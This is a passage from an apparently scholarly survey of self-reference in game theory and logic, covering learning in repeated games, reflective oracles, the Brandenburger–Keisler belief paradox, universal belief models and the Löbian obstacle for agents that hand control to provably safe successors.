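We can check this with the payoffs used earlier, counting each round nine tenths as much as the one before. Ana gives probability q to g₅ and 1 − q to g∞. Measured from round 5, defecting at once gives her 3 + 9 = 12. Cooperating until Ben defects gives her 20 if he uses g∞ and 10.1 if he uses g₅, so her expected payoff is 20 − 9.9q. If q is below about 0.81, she should therefore use g∞, which cooperates until he defects. If q is higher, she should use g₄, which defects in round 5.

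*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that if we add *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the class may no longer contain a player's best strategy. Suppose both players have just defected, and Ana thinks that Ben may be using tit for tat. If she cares enough about the future, she should cooperate once, because if he is using it, he will start cooperating again. Neither tit for tat nor any grim-trigger strategy would cooperate at that point.

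### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar has a similar example for Matching Pennies. The class contains "always heads", "always tails" and "toss a fair coin each time", and both players give each a probability of one third. After the first round, Ana's best strategy is to keep playing whatever Ben played first, and Ben's is to keep playing the opposite of what Ana played first. Neither strategy is in the class.

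If both start with heads, Ana plays heads in every round and Ben plays tails in every round after the first. Ana loses all those rounds and never learns why, because the only strategy in the class that fits Ben's moves is the coin toss. She therefore believes that he is tossing a coin and that heads is as good a choice as tails.

In the published version of the same paper, Nachbar (1997) proves that in many repeated games, if beliefs are diverse enough, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, extends the result to players who randomise and only approximately optimise. It shows that no class of strategies and beliefs can satisfy all of these conditions:

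- *Learnability.* When both players use strategies from the class, their forecasts of the next move come close to the true probabilities, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.
- *Consistency.* For every ε above zero, each player has a strategy in the class that comes within ε of the best expected payoff after every history the player thinks possible.
- *Purity.* For every strategy in the class, the class also contains a strategy that never randomises and makes only moves to which the first strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
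- *Translation.* Take any non-random strategy of Ana's in the class and any rule for translating her moves into Ben's. Ben's part of the class contains a non-random strategy that makes the translated move in nearly every round when the two play each other. The same holds with Ana and Ben exchanged.

Nachbar combines the last two into one diversity condition. Many natural classes satisfy it, such as all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds, or all strategies that a computer program can carry out, with or without random numbers.

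The theorem holds however much the players care about the future, provided that the most a player can guarantee with one fixed move is less than that player's threat point. In Matching Pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, these amounts are 0 and 1/2. A weaker condition, that neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the others, is enough if the players care little enough about the future. The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies neither condition, because defecting is always better and the guaranteed amount and the threat point are both 1, so the grim-trigger example doesn't contradict the theorem.

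The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". Suppose Ana plays Matching Pennies using any non-random strategy in the class. The translation condition ensures that Ben's part of the class contains a strategy that does the opposite of hers in nearly every round. If he used it, she would come to predict his moves, by learnability, and would see that she was going to keep losing. So her strategy is not even nearly optimal given her beliefs. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is nearly optimal only if the moves it makes are nearly optimal. The class would then, by purity, contain a nearly optimal non-random strategy, which we have already ruled out.

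Enlarging the class doesn't solve this as long as it stays diverse, because a player who can predict more strategies needs a more complicated strategy to exploit those predictions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that learnability is too strong a requirement. Players can reach a Nash equilibrium if they can learn to predict optimal play, even if they couldn't have learned to predict every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

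### Foster and Young's uncertain payoffs

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. They changed the players' payoffs by small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, and showed that in some simple games the players then almost never learn to predict each other or come close to a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Ana gets 1 + e for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. In a single round, she is willing to randomise only if both choices give her the same expected payoff, so Ben must play heads with probability 1/(2 + e). If e is 0.02, this is about 0.495. But Ben doesn't know e, so he could only play exactly this probability by chance, which has probability zero. With probability one, then, Ana strictly prefers one side and doesn't randomise, and the same is true of Ben. If they learned to predict each other, one of them would be losing and would have a reason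 to change moves.

### Reflective oracles

In Nash's theory, players of Matching Pennies avoid the contradiction by choosing heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced *reflective oracles* to obtain this result for programs that treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the world.

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that machines can consult, and the questions are about machines that consult the same device. Each query names a machine M and a probability p, and amounts to asking whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. If M always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

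- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random with any odds.

A machine M can query the oracle about itself, with p = 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. M is Scriven's contrary agent written as a program. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

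| Suppose M outputs 1 with probability | Then the oracle answers | So M really outputs 1 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1/2 | always 1 | 0 |
| less than 1/2 | always 0 | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | 1 half the time | 1/2 |

Only the last row is consistent, so 1 − a = 1/2 and a = 1/2. The oracle has to answer this query by tossing a fair coin. If the machine used p = 1/3 instead, it would have to output 1 with probability 1/3, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 2/3.

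We saw that the operation "answer 1 if p is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise" has no fixed point. The oracle avoids this problem because it can randomize its answer with any odds when p is exactly 1/2, where the operation jumps from 1 to 0. Fallenstein and colleagues use this freedom and a general fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can answer all queries consistently.

A machine can use the oracle to estimate any other machine's probabilities. It tries p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. M could estimate its own probability this way, but no finite number of queries would distinguish a probability of exactly 1/2 from one very slightly higher, so M still couldn't reliably do the opposite.

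Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns a 1 some probability between 0.3 and 0.5. It doesn't reveal whether the machine finishes, and Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can use a reflective oracle as a halting oracle.

### Matching Pennies with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues show that a player with two possible moves can find a best move with one query. The player's program describes a second machine that is more likely to output 1 than 0 exactly when the first move has the higher expected payoff. The program then queries whether that machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and plays the first move if the answer is yes and the second if it is no.

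In Matching Pennies, Ana in effect asks the oracle whether Ben is more likely to play heads than tails. If he were, she would always play heads, so he would always play tails, which is a contradiction. If he were more likely to play tails, she would always play tails, so he would always play heads, which is also a contradiction. So he must play heads exactly half the time. Ana must do the same, because otherwise Ben would have a clear best move and wouldn't randomise. The random choices come from the oracle's answers rather than from coin tosses in either program. Each player can work out the other's odds, but not what the other will do in a particular round.

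The result applies to every game with finitely many players and moves. The players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries according to the rules above, and every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues were the first to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class of strategies, using reflective oracles. They list all machines that can consult a given reflective oracle. Some of these machines may fail to choose a move, so the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, and every machine then defines a complete strategy. The resulting class includes every computable strategy.

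A player can give each strategy in the list a positive probability, for instance by giving shorter programs more weight. A machine with the oracle can then forecast the opponent's next move by combining the forecasts of all these strategies. It can also find a best response by comparing expected payoffs and using the oracle to break ties. The best response is therefore in the class, because a machine with the oracle can compute it.

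Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the class violates purity. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves the violation with a diagonal argument. The argument uses a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what machine number t will probably do and then does the opposite. Every non-random strategy in the class is machine number t for some t, and in round t it makes a move that the new strategy certainly avoids. So the class contains no non-random version of the new strategy, and Nachbar's step from random to non-random strategies fails.

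The solution avoids Foster and Young's result in a different way. Wyeth and colleagues require computable payoffs, whereas Foster and Young drew theirs from all real numbers in a range, almost none of which are computable. The oracle also determines how to complete machines that may not finish, so it affects the players' exact beliefs and can make two moves exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's theorem still applies to players with arbitrary real payoffs.

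### What the players learn

Having a grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies. Ana repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever, and Ben always plays heads, so Ana wins two thirds of the rounds. Ben could win every round by learning her pattern. But if he starts out strongly believing that playing tails will probably end all his future rewards, he never tries it. Ana can have a similar belief about leaving her pattern. Both play best responses to their beliefs, and neither finds out that the beliefs are wrong.

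To avoid this, Leike and colleagues have the players use *Thompson sampling*. Each player picks a possible environment at random, weighted by their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were real, and then picks again. This makes them try actions they would otherwise avoid. The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response then approaches 1 in any computable game, known or unknown.

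Leike and colleagues said that, for players who know the game, convergence followed from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, found that it had neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved that the theorem's conditions held. Leike and colleagues had also wrongly claimed that the players must know that their opponents update beliefs and play best responses.

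The later paper constructs the class and shows that it contains a strategy ζ that can serve as a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. For every strategy in the class, ζ gives each sequence of moves at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy does. In any computable repeated game, if every player uses ζ to predict the others and plays a best response from the class, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

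In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future therefore come to choose heads about half the time. This can happen even though a player with fixed beliefs always has a best response that doesn't randomise, because the class may not contain that response. A player who lets the oracle break ties stays in the class, and the oracle may break them at random.

### Approximating the oracle

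No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer to each query so that the answers approach the right one. We can't in general tell how close the current answer is.

Their program builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it assigns answers to the first k queries, using only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the relevant machines for k steps and checks whether their behaviour contradicts the answers. If it does, the program tries other answers, and if none work, it goes back and changes an earlier stage. Each stage has only finitely many possible answers, so the program eventually stops changing it. But it may keep an answer for a very long time before a machine that has been running since the beginning contradicts it.

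Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. both conclude that the strategies in their convergence theorems are limit-computable, because they can choose an oracle that is limit-computable.

### Agents that predict themselves

In the solutions so far, players learn about their opponents and the game, but not about their own strategies. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, which predict their own actions as well as everything else. They call a world that includes the agent a universe. They solve the grain of truth problem for a class of universes that contains all the computable ones and also universes in which embedded agents interact.

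If Ana has learned that she and Ben tend to act alike, she treats her own choice as evidence about his. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an embedded agent that recognises the similarity therefore cooperates. The players described by Fallenstein and colleagues defect in the same game because they treat their opponent's move as independent of their own. Hofstadter's superrational players had to assume that they would choose alike, but embedded agents can learn from experience how similar they are.

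Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent plays a best response to its beliefs about a universe that includes the agent itself. Those beliefs can still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

They also propose another kind of oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about the predictions of one combined forecast over all machines that consult it. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign outputs to machines that never finish. But all the agents have to start with the same beliefs, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan. With an ordinary reflective oracle, embedded agents can have different initial beliefs and plan without a limit.

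### Is this a solution?

The players may start with different beliefs about each other, but they must all consult the same reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can keep left or right. They pass safely if they both keep left or both keep right. The game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin. Each equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

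If Ana's oracle gives the first equilibrium and Ben's gives the second, she keeps left and he keeps right. Her oracle correctly describes what his program would do if it consulted her oracle, but his program consults his own. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle in general, but suggest that it might be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

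The oracle also determines some of what the players were supposed to work out by learning. In the road example, it selects an equilibrium before the drivers meet. Nachbar had argued that beliefs can be both learnable and consistent only if they already contain some assumption about equilibrium. He also describes a similar result by David Canning from 1992. Canning restricted which decision procedures players could use so that each player would have a best response among those allowed. In games with several equilibria, each of his restrictions contained a rule for choosing among them.

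In a repeated game, Ana still has to learn which strategy Ben is using, because her beliefs cover every strategy in the class. The oracle determines how the machines that consult it would behave, but it doesn't reveal which machine Ben has chosen.

Real players would also have to approximate the oracle's answers. Suppose Ana's program spends a million steps in each round on the approximation and then moves. Its forecasts are then computable, so by Putnam's construction there is a computable opponent that always makes the move to which her program assigns a lower probability. That opponent has to finish running Ana's program before it moves, so it needs more time than her program has.

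## Can a model of a game contain every belief the players could have about each other?

Players who try to predict each other need beliefs that allow for the strategies their opponents actually use. Game theorists also study what one player, Ann, believes about the beliefs of another, Bob, what he believes about hers, and so on. They represent these beliefs with a *belief model*, which lists the states each player could be in. A state describes what the player believes about the other, and usually which move the player chooses. Ideally, one model would contain every belief the players could have. In 2006, Brandenburger and Keisler showed in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* that no model can do this if the players can describe the model in ordinary logic.

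### Why a missing belief matters

Suppose a model of the two drivers on the narrow road includes only states in which each expects the other to keep left. Rational drivers will then always keep left. But this follows from the beliefs the modeller excluded, not from rationality alone, because the drivers would do just as well if both kept right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* calls such restrictions substantive assumptions. They can be reasonable, for example if the drivers live in a country where everyone keeps left. But a theorist who wants to know what follows from rationality alone has to avoid them.

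The economist Larry Samuelson used the following game in 1992 to show how hard it can be to reason about cautious players. Ann's payoffs come first.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann plays down** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up is never worse for Ann than down, and it is better if Bob plays right, so a cautious Ann plays up. Bob expects this and plays left. But if Ann is certain that he will play left, both of her moves give her 1, and she no longer has a reason to avoid down.

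Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Keisler dealt with this problem by giving players secondary hypotheses, which they consider infinitely less likely than their main hypothesis but do not rule out. Ann can then expect Bob to play left and still prefer up in case he plays right. Their analysis of such repeated reasoning also requires a *complete* belief model, which contains every belief of the relevant kind.

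### Believing and assuming

The paradox depends on a distinction between two attitudes:

- Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state she considers possible for him.
- Ann *assumes* a statement about Bob if she considers possible all the states in which it is true, and no others.

A player's assumption is the player's strongest belief about the other player, the one that implies all the rest. Suppose that in a game of Matching Pennies, Ann considers possible exactly those states in which Bob plays heads and expects her to play tails. She believes that he will play heads, but she doesn't assume it, because she rules out states in which he plays heads and expects her to play heads. She assumes that he will play heads and expects her to play tails.

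A belief model is complete for a language if, for every statement about one player that is true in at least one state, the other player has a state in which they assume it. If a statement is true in some state but the other player never assumes it, the model has a *hole* at that statement.

If the language has a statement for every set of states, we can prove by counting that the model must have a hole. Suppose Bob has two states. They form three nonempty sets, so Ann needs at least three states to assume each of them. But her three states form seven nonempty sets, and Bob can't assume each of those with only two states. Cantor's theorem extends this argument to infinite models.

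Most languages have far fewer statements than this. If the statements can be listed, an infinite model has enough states to assign one to each statement. Brandenburger and Keisler show that this works if the language describes only facts such as the players' moves. A language that also describes their beliefs leads to a difficulty like the one in the grain of truth problem, because giving Ann a new belief can change which statements are true of her, and so what Bob needs to be able to assume.

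### The impossible belief

Brandenburger and Keisler's paradox concerns this belief:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Bob's assumption is wrong if he rules out Ann's actual state. So statement D, "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", means that in every state she considers possible for Bob, he rules out her actual state. Bob can assume D without contradiction. For example, he might think that Ann disagrees with him about everything. The contradiction arises only if Ann believes that he assumes D.

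Suppose she does. Then in every state she considers possible for Bob, the states he considers possible for her are exactly those in which D is true. We can now ask whether D is true in her actual state.

1. Suppose D is true. Ann considers at least one state possible for Bob. In that state he assumes D, so he considers her actual state possible. But since D is true, he must rule it out.
2. Suppose D is false. Then in some state that Ann considers possible for Bob, he considers her actual state possible. But he assumes D, so he considers possible only states in which D is true. So D is true after all.

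Therefore, no belief model has a state in which Ann holds this belief. The argument resembles the one about H, who had to help all and only the agents who do not help themselves, but here the circularity involves two people's beliefs.

Philosophers already knew of other statements that a person cannot believe. G. E. Moore's example was "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which may well be true of Ann. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) compares Moore's sentence with Brandenburger and Keisler's paradox. To show that Ann can't believe Moore's sentence, we have to assume that her beliefs are consistent and that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. The paradox requires only the first assumption, and Brandenburger and Keisler's models don't have to describe what Ann believes about herself.

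Holliday and Pacuit argue that a similar paradox arises if we replace "Bob's assumption" with "the strangest proposition that Bob believes". Their version requires Ann to be right about her own beliefs, but it doesn't require Bob to have a single strongest belief, so it avoids the objection that people don't have one.

### Where the holes are

*First-order logic* is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", applied here to the players' states. With symbols for which states each player considers possible, it can express D. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. Every model must have a hole at one of these statements:

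0. A statement that is true in every state
1. Bob rules out nothing
2. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
3. Bob believes statement 2
4. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
5. Bob assumes statement 4

Statement 4 is D, and statement 5 is what Ann cannot believe. The earlier statements are needed because completeness covers only statements that are true in some state. If D were never true, completeness would not require that Bob be able to assume it.

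Suppose there are no holes at these statements. Then Bob has a state in which he assumes something trivially true about Ann and so rules out nothing. Statement 1 is therefore true in some state, so Ann has a state in which she believes it. It follows that Bob has a state in which he believes statement 2, and Ann has one in which she believes statement 3.

D must be true in this last state. If it were false, Ann would consider possible a state of Bob's in which he considers her actual state possible. Since she believes statement 3, Bob believes statement 2 in that state. He considers her actual state possible, so statement 2 is true there, and she believes that he rules out nothing. Since she considers his state possible, he rules out nothing in it. He therefore considers all of Ann's states possible, and because he believes statement 2, she believes in all of them that he rules out nothing.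 In one of them she considers all of Bob's states possible, so Bob would rule out nothing in any state. But the definition of a belief model requires that he sometimes rules something out.

Since D is true in some state, Bob has a state in which he assumes it. Statement 5 is then true in that state, so Ann has a state in which she believes it. But we have shown that she has no such state.

The location of the hole depends on the model. If Bob has several states and Ann always considers only one of them possible, there is a hole at a statement that is trivially true of Bob. The list must continue past statement 4, because Brandenburger and Keisler construct a model with no holes at statements 0 to 4.

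Game theorists build belief models and use first-order logic to reason about them. Brandenburger and Keisler see no good reason to deny the players the same tools. But players who have these tools can think about some statements that they cannot assume, even if they never make a mistake in reasoning.

### Three ways to avoid the holes

We can avoid the holes by requiring only that players can *believe* every statement that is true in some state. Suppose each player has two states and always considers exactly one of the other player's states possible.

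| State | The only state the player considers possible |
|---|---|
| Ann 1 | Bob 1 |
| Ann 2 | Bob 2 |
| Bob 1 | Ann 2 |
| Bob 2 | Ann 1 |

If a statement is true of Bob in one of his states, Ann believes it in the state where she considers only that state of Bob's possible. The same holds for Bob's beliefs about Ann. D is true in both of Ann's states. In Ann 1, for example, she considers only Bob 1 possible, and in Bob 1 he rules out Ann 1. To assume D, Bob would have to consider both of Ann's states possible. He never does, so "Bob assumes D" is never true, and Ann doesn't need a state in which she believes it.

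Brandenburger and Keisler construct similar models for players with any sets of strategies. The paradox shows that Bob never assumes D in any model of this kind, but he can still believe D by believing something more specific.

We can also require completeness for only one player. If Bob has two states, we can give Ann three, one for each nonempty set of his states. She can then assume every statement that is true of him in some state. But the paradox also requires Bob to be able to assume D, and completeness for Ann doesn't guarantee this. Completeness for Bob alone lets him assume D if it is ever true, but doesn't give Ann a state in which she believes that he assumes it. The disadvantage is that the model treats the two players differently even if they are equally good at thinking about each other.

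The third option limits the language. In a *positive language*, players can use "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but not "not". They can say that Ann considers possible some state in which Bob considers her actual state possible. D is the negation of that statement, so they cannot express it. They can still express some denials without "not". In Matching Pennies, for instance, they can say "Bob will play tails" instead of "Bob will not play heads".

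To construct complete models for positive languages, Brandenburger and Keisler use topology, which describes when points are close to each other. They arrange the states so that players can assume exactly the nonempty *compact* sets. In the spaces they use, a set is compact if it includes every state that a sequence of its members approaches. Among the numbers from 0 to 1, those up to 1/2 form a compact set, but those above 1/2 do not, because 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on approach 1/2, which is not in the set. Negating a statement can therefore turn a compact set into one that is not compact, while the operations of the positive language always produce compact sets.

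Part of each player's state can be an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Brandenburger and Keisler match these sequences to compact sets so that every nonempty compact set of the other player's states has at least one sequence. A complete model for the positive language therefore exists when there are finitely or countably many strategies. The first-order theorem still applies, so D cannot define a compact set, and some sequence of states in which D is true must approach a state in which D is false.

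One could also change the logic instead of restricting the players' language. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox* (Baskent, 2015) gives models that solve the paradox using paraconsistent logic, which allows some contradictions without implying that every statement is true.

### Reducing two players to one

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain why the paradox needs one "believes" followed by one "assumes", which isn't obvious from the original proof. They combine the two players' beliefs into a single table, then apply Lawvere's argument about diagonals and fixed points to it.

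The table's rows and columns are Ann's states. Let R(x, z) be "yes" if in state x Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her state z possible. The diagonal entry R(x, x) is "yes" exactly when D is false in x. Suppose that in state x Ann believes that Bob assumes a statement p about her. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers possible exactly those of her states in which p is true. So R(x, z) is "yes" exactly when p is true in z, and the row for x is the pattern of p.

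If p is D, the row for x has to reverse every diagonal entry, including its own. As with H, this is impossible because swapping "yes" and "no" has no fixed point.

This is also why positive languages avoid the contradiction. Without negation, an operation can only leave an answer unchanged, always give "yes" or always give "no", and each of these has a fixed point. Abramsky and Zvesper show that the argument extends to any number of players, as when Ann believes that Cleo believes that Bob assumes something about Ann. Each "believes" passes the pattern back along the chain, but the last player must assume p, not just believe it, because a belief would not determine the whole row.

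Pacuit (2007), in *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox*, studies which kind of logic can express the argument. *Modal logic* adds phrases such as "Ann believes that" to ordinary logic. As Yamada notes, the usual versions cannot express the condition that defines D, because they can't refer back from Bob's beliefs to Ann's actual state. Pacuit proves the paradox as a theorem in a *hybrid logic*, which has names for individual states. So a language with chains of phrases like "Ann believes that Bob believes that", however long, produces the paradox only if it also has a way to refer to a particular state or a basic term for D.

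Brandenburger and Keisler's own modal version does add a term for D. They left open whether a model could be complete for the statements in that language that don't use "assumes". The players would still have to be able to assume each of these statements, but none of the statements could describe what a player assumes.

### Universal models

A complete model includes every belief the players could have about the states it contains, but other models may contain states that it lacks. A *universal* model contains all other models of its kind, in the sense that each of them fits into it in exactly one way that preserves the players' beliefs.

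Whether a universal model exists depends on the kind of belief. In the 1960s, John Harsanyi introduced models in which each player has a type that assigns probabilities to the other players' types. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved that there is a *universal type space* containing all possible types. Their proof relied on topological assumptions, but *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) proved that a universal type space exists even without them.

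Heifetz and Samet proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (1998) that there is no universal knowledge space. We can describe what the players know by starting with facts about the world, then adding statements about who knows those facts, then statements about who knows those statements, and so on. There may be more to add even after infinitely many levels. The *rank* of a knowledge space is the number of levels needed before further levels add nothing new, and it can be infinite. A knowledge space fits only into spaces of equal or higher rank. For any rank there is a space with a higher one, so no single space contains them all.

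An agent's knowledge at the finite levels may not determine what she knows at the infinite level, but her probabilities at the finite levels do determine her probability there, because probabilities are continuous. Suppose that N is either a whole number or infinite, and that for every whole number n, Ann considers it possible that N is at least n. This doesn't settle whether she thinks N could be infinite. But if her probability that N is at least n falls towards 0.3 as n grows, then her probability that N is infinite must be exactly 0.3.

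The argument from rank no longer applies if we stop at a fixed level. *Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a standard space for each level, finite or infinite, but there is no last level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the negative result also depends partly on the language used to describe the players' knowledge. *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces* (Fukuda, 2024) constructs a largest model for non-probabilistic beliefs, including knowledge.

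A universal model contains every other model of its kind, but it can still be incomplete, meaning that it lacks some beliefs about its own states. Martin Meier constructed a universal space for players who have both knowledge and probabilistic beliefs, and Pintér (2013) proved in *On the completeness of the universal knowledge-belief space* that this space is not complete.

Brandenburger and Keisler called for a general account of how universal and complete models are related, and Abramsky and Zvesper provide part of one. They begin with a single type for each player and repeatedly replace the types with sets of states built from the other player's previous types. If this process converges, each type corresponds to exactly one permitted set of the other player's states, so the model is complete for those sets. It also has a uniqueness property like that of a universal model. The process converges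 only if the permitted sets are restricted, for instance to compact sets, because no model has enough types for every set of the other player's states.

### Is there a logic for game theory with complete models?

Brandenburger and Keisler also asked whether any logic could satisfy three conditions. First, every game must have a belief model that is complete for the logic. Second, the logic must be able to express ideas such as "Ann is rational" and "Bob believes that Ann is rational". Third, game theorists must be able to combine these models and ideas to derive familiar predictions about how people play.

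Positive languages satisfy the first condition for games with finitely or countably many strategies, but Brandenburger and Keisler don't show that these languages satisfy the other two. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, like Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, derived familiar predictions from complete models, but they obtained completeness from topological conditions on the players' beliefs and did not specify a logic for the players to use. Abramsky and Zvesper show that some of their models also support "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but they don't derive predictions about games from these models.

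The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the paradox, in an entry revised in June 2025, mentions no logic that satisfies all three conditions, so the question still seems to be open.

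## Can an agent trust every agent that reasons as it does?

Agents often have to rely on reasoning they have not seen. A manager handing over to her successor doesn't know which problems he will face, and if he is better at the job than she is, she couldn't predict his solutions even if she did. She can only examine how he reasons. If he reasons exactly as she does, trusting him seems to require only that she trust herself. But agents who act only on what they can prove cannot trust even their own reasoning before they have seen it.

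### The Löbian obstacle

Ana operates a dam above a town. She does only what a theory T proves to be safe, where T might be PA or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. She now wants to leave the dam to Ben, who uses the same theory and follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The handover is also an action, so she has to prove in T that it is safe. She reasons as follows:

1. Ben will open a gate only if T proves that opening it is safe.
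2. If T proves that opening a gate is safe, then it is safe.
3. So Ben will open a gate only if it is safe.

Ana can prove line 1 by reading Ben's instructions, and line 3 follows from the first two. The problem is line 2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and called the problem the *Löbian obstacle*. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that opening gate 5 is safe, then opening it is safe" only if T proves that opening gate 5 is safe. So if Ana could prove line 2 for every gate, T would prove that every gate is safe to open, including one that would flood the town.

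Trusting T about everything, not just about gates, would be even worse. T would then prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it would prove that it never proves "0 = 1", and therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

Ana can still approve Ben if she can check every decision he might make. With three gates and ten possible weather reports, she would have only thirty cases to check. She also doesn't need line 2 if Ben shows her each proof before he acts, because she can check it herself. The obstacle arises when she knows that he will have a proof but not what it will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to be able to approve successors whose actions they cannot predict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) adopt the same requirement in *Understanding Trust* and call it the *Vingean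 principle*.

A program that rewrites its own code is in Ana's position, and its next version is in Ben's. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a program that has a default action and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. The program accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof in T that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. Its designers can argue that the program will do at least as well as the default, because they believe what T proves. But the program cannot use this argument to approve a new version with the same design and theory, because the argument would need line 2. Even if the program keeps its code unchanged, it relies on what that code will do next.

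The same problem affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that this is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine also cannot prove that a rewrite would be strictly better, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" that any action is best, and might happen to choose the one that really is.

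*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle if agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. These logics treat knowledge and belief much as PA treats provability, so they also satisfy Löb's theorem. A logic of knowledge adds "if I know P, then P" for every P, and Löb's theorem then makes every P a theorem. A logic of belief usually adds only that nobody believes a contradiction, but this amounts to "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is enough to prove that 0 = 1. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

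### Trusting only weaker theories

The simplest remedy is a level restriction. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves P, then P" for every P. If Ana uses T₇ and Ben uses T₆, she can prove line 2 for his theory and approve the handover. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add an axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists.

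The disadvantage is that the levels run out. Ben can hand over to someone who uses T₅, and so on, but after seven handovers the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another. Starting higher only delays this. Even if Ana uses all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on at once, she has to choose one of them for Ben, and the levels then run out as before. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each successor can prove only part of what its predecessor could. Yet agents usually hand over to successors they hope will be better.

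### One theory with a parameter

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an infinite line of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and no agent's theory is weaker than some chosen minimum. In one kind of construction, all the agents use a single theory with a parameter κ, a symbol for an unspecified whole number. A simple version adds this rule to PA for every statement P(κ):

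*If T proves P(κ), and κ is greater than 0, then P(κ − 1).*

We can check from outside that everything T proves is true, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the rule never applies, so T adds nothing to PA. If κ is 1, the rule adds that T's theorems are true when κ is 0, which we have just seen. If κ is 2, it adds that they are true when κ is 1, and so on.

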